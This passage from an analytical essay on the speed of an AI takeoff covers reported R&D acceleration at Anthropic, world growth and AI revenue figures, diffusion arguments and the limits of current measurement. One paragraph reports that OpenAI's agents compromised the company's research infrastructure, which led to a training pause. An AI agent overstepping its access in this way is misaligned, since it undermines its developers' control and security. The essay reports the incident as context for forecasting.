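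Later reports from Anthropic's staff allow a crude update. If the speed-up went from fourfold in March 2026 to twelvefold in early November, it tripled in about eight months. Over those months the index would have risen by 9 points at its long-run pace, or by 13 at the pace of the past year. That puts the gain per point between 9% and 12%, still short of 15%. People may well exaggerate how much AI helps them, but the ratio would still be right if they exaggerated by the same factor both times. A bigger weakness is that the estimate compares an organised poll with informal remarks.

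The acceleration measured so far probably still needs outside support from new chips and new staff, which would tend to stretch a takeoff towards years. But the shortfall is small compared with the uncertainty, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further over the next year.

### Growth and adoption outside the laboratories

World output is still growing at a normal rate. In October 2025 the International Monetary Fund forecast growth of 3.2% that year and 3.1% in 2026. At that rate output doubles in about 22 years, and growth would have to be six times as fast to double it in four. So research has sped up, at least at one company, before economic growth has. Kokotajlo expected this order, though Christiano's four-year doubling could still happen before superintelligence if the remaining steps take long enough.

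The revenue of AI companies is rising much faster than world output. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts growth in the leading companies' combined revenue at 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and eightfold a year so far in 2026. Christiano calculated that the boundary between a slow and a fast takeoff lies at a little over threefold growth in AI output a year. If AI output kept growing eightfold a year, the economy's first one-year doubling would begin when AI produced a sixth as much as people. Over the previous four years, total output would have risen by about 17%, not counting ordinary growth, far short of the doubling that a slow takeoff requires.

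Revenue is a poor stand-in for output, though, and the recent figure partly reflects the rising share from Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year. AI revenue is still well under 1% of the world economy. Few things grow eightfold a year for long, and Christiano expected physical investment to slow AI's effect.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI to be transformative and its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to check and its performance on open-ended ones. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

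This is mainly an argument about diffusion. It gives good reason to doubt that output will double in four years, let alone one, and growth figures so far support it. It has much less bearing on how long a takeoff would last inside a company that is eager to use AI. AI companies also have to reorganise, but OpenAI's agents went from working fewer hours than its researchers to working three times as many within about three months, a speed few hospitals or ministries will match.

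Organisations can slow research when they decide to, though slowing one model is evidently easier than slowing a whole company. In July 2026, OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. When it added restrictions on its Astra model in August, the computing power for that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the lost computing power went to work on other models.

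### What the measurements can't reach

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR considered most informative, including measures of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other developers. Outsiders therefore can't check the claim that AI caused the acceleration, and that claim matters more to the length of a takeoff than the acceleration itself. The benchmarks behind the public evidence are also close to saturation, and once models answer nearly every question correctly, the index can't measure how much better the next model is.

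The share of code that AI writes has a similar limit. It can't go above 100%, so it will stop rising at about the time a takeoff might start. Surveys depend on people remembering how they worked without AI, which gets harder every year. Epoch AI's test can show that two models failed to match one human discovery, but not how many months will pass before a model succeeds. Statistics on world output arrive late and would miss an AI that a company used only for its own research.

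No measurement yet covers a period in which AI did most of the research. The 2026 figures describe people working with AI on problems their managers still choose. They can't show whether the next doubling of the pace would take less time than the last, or how long any acceleration would last once people were no longer the slowest part of the process.
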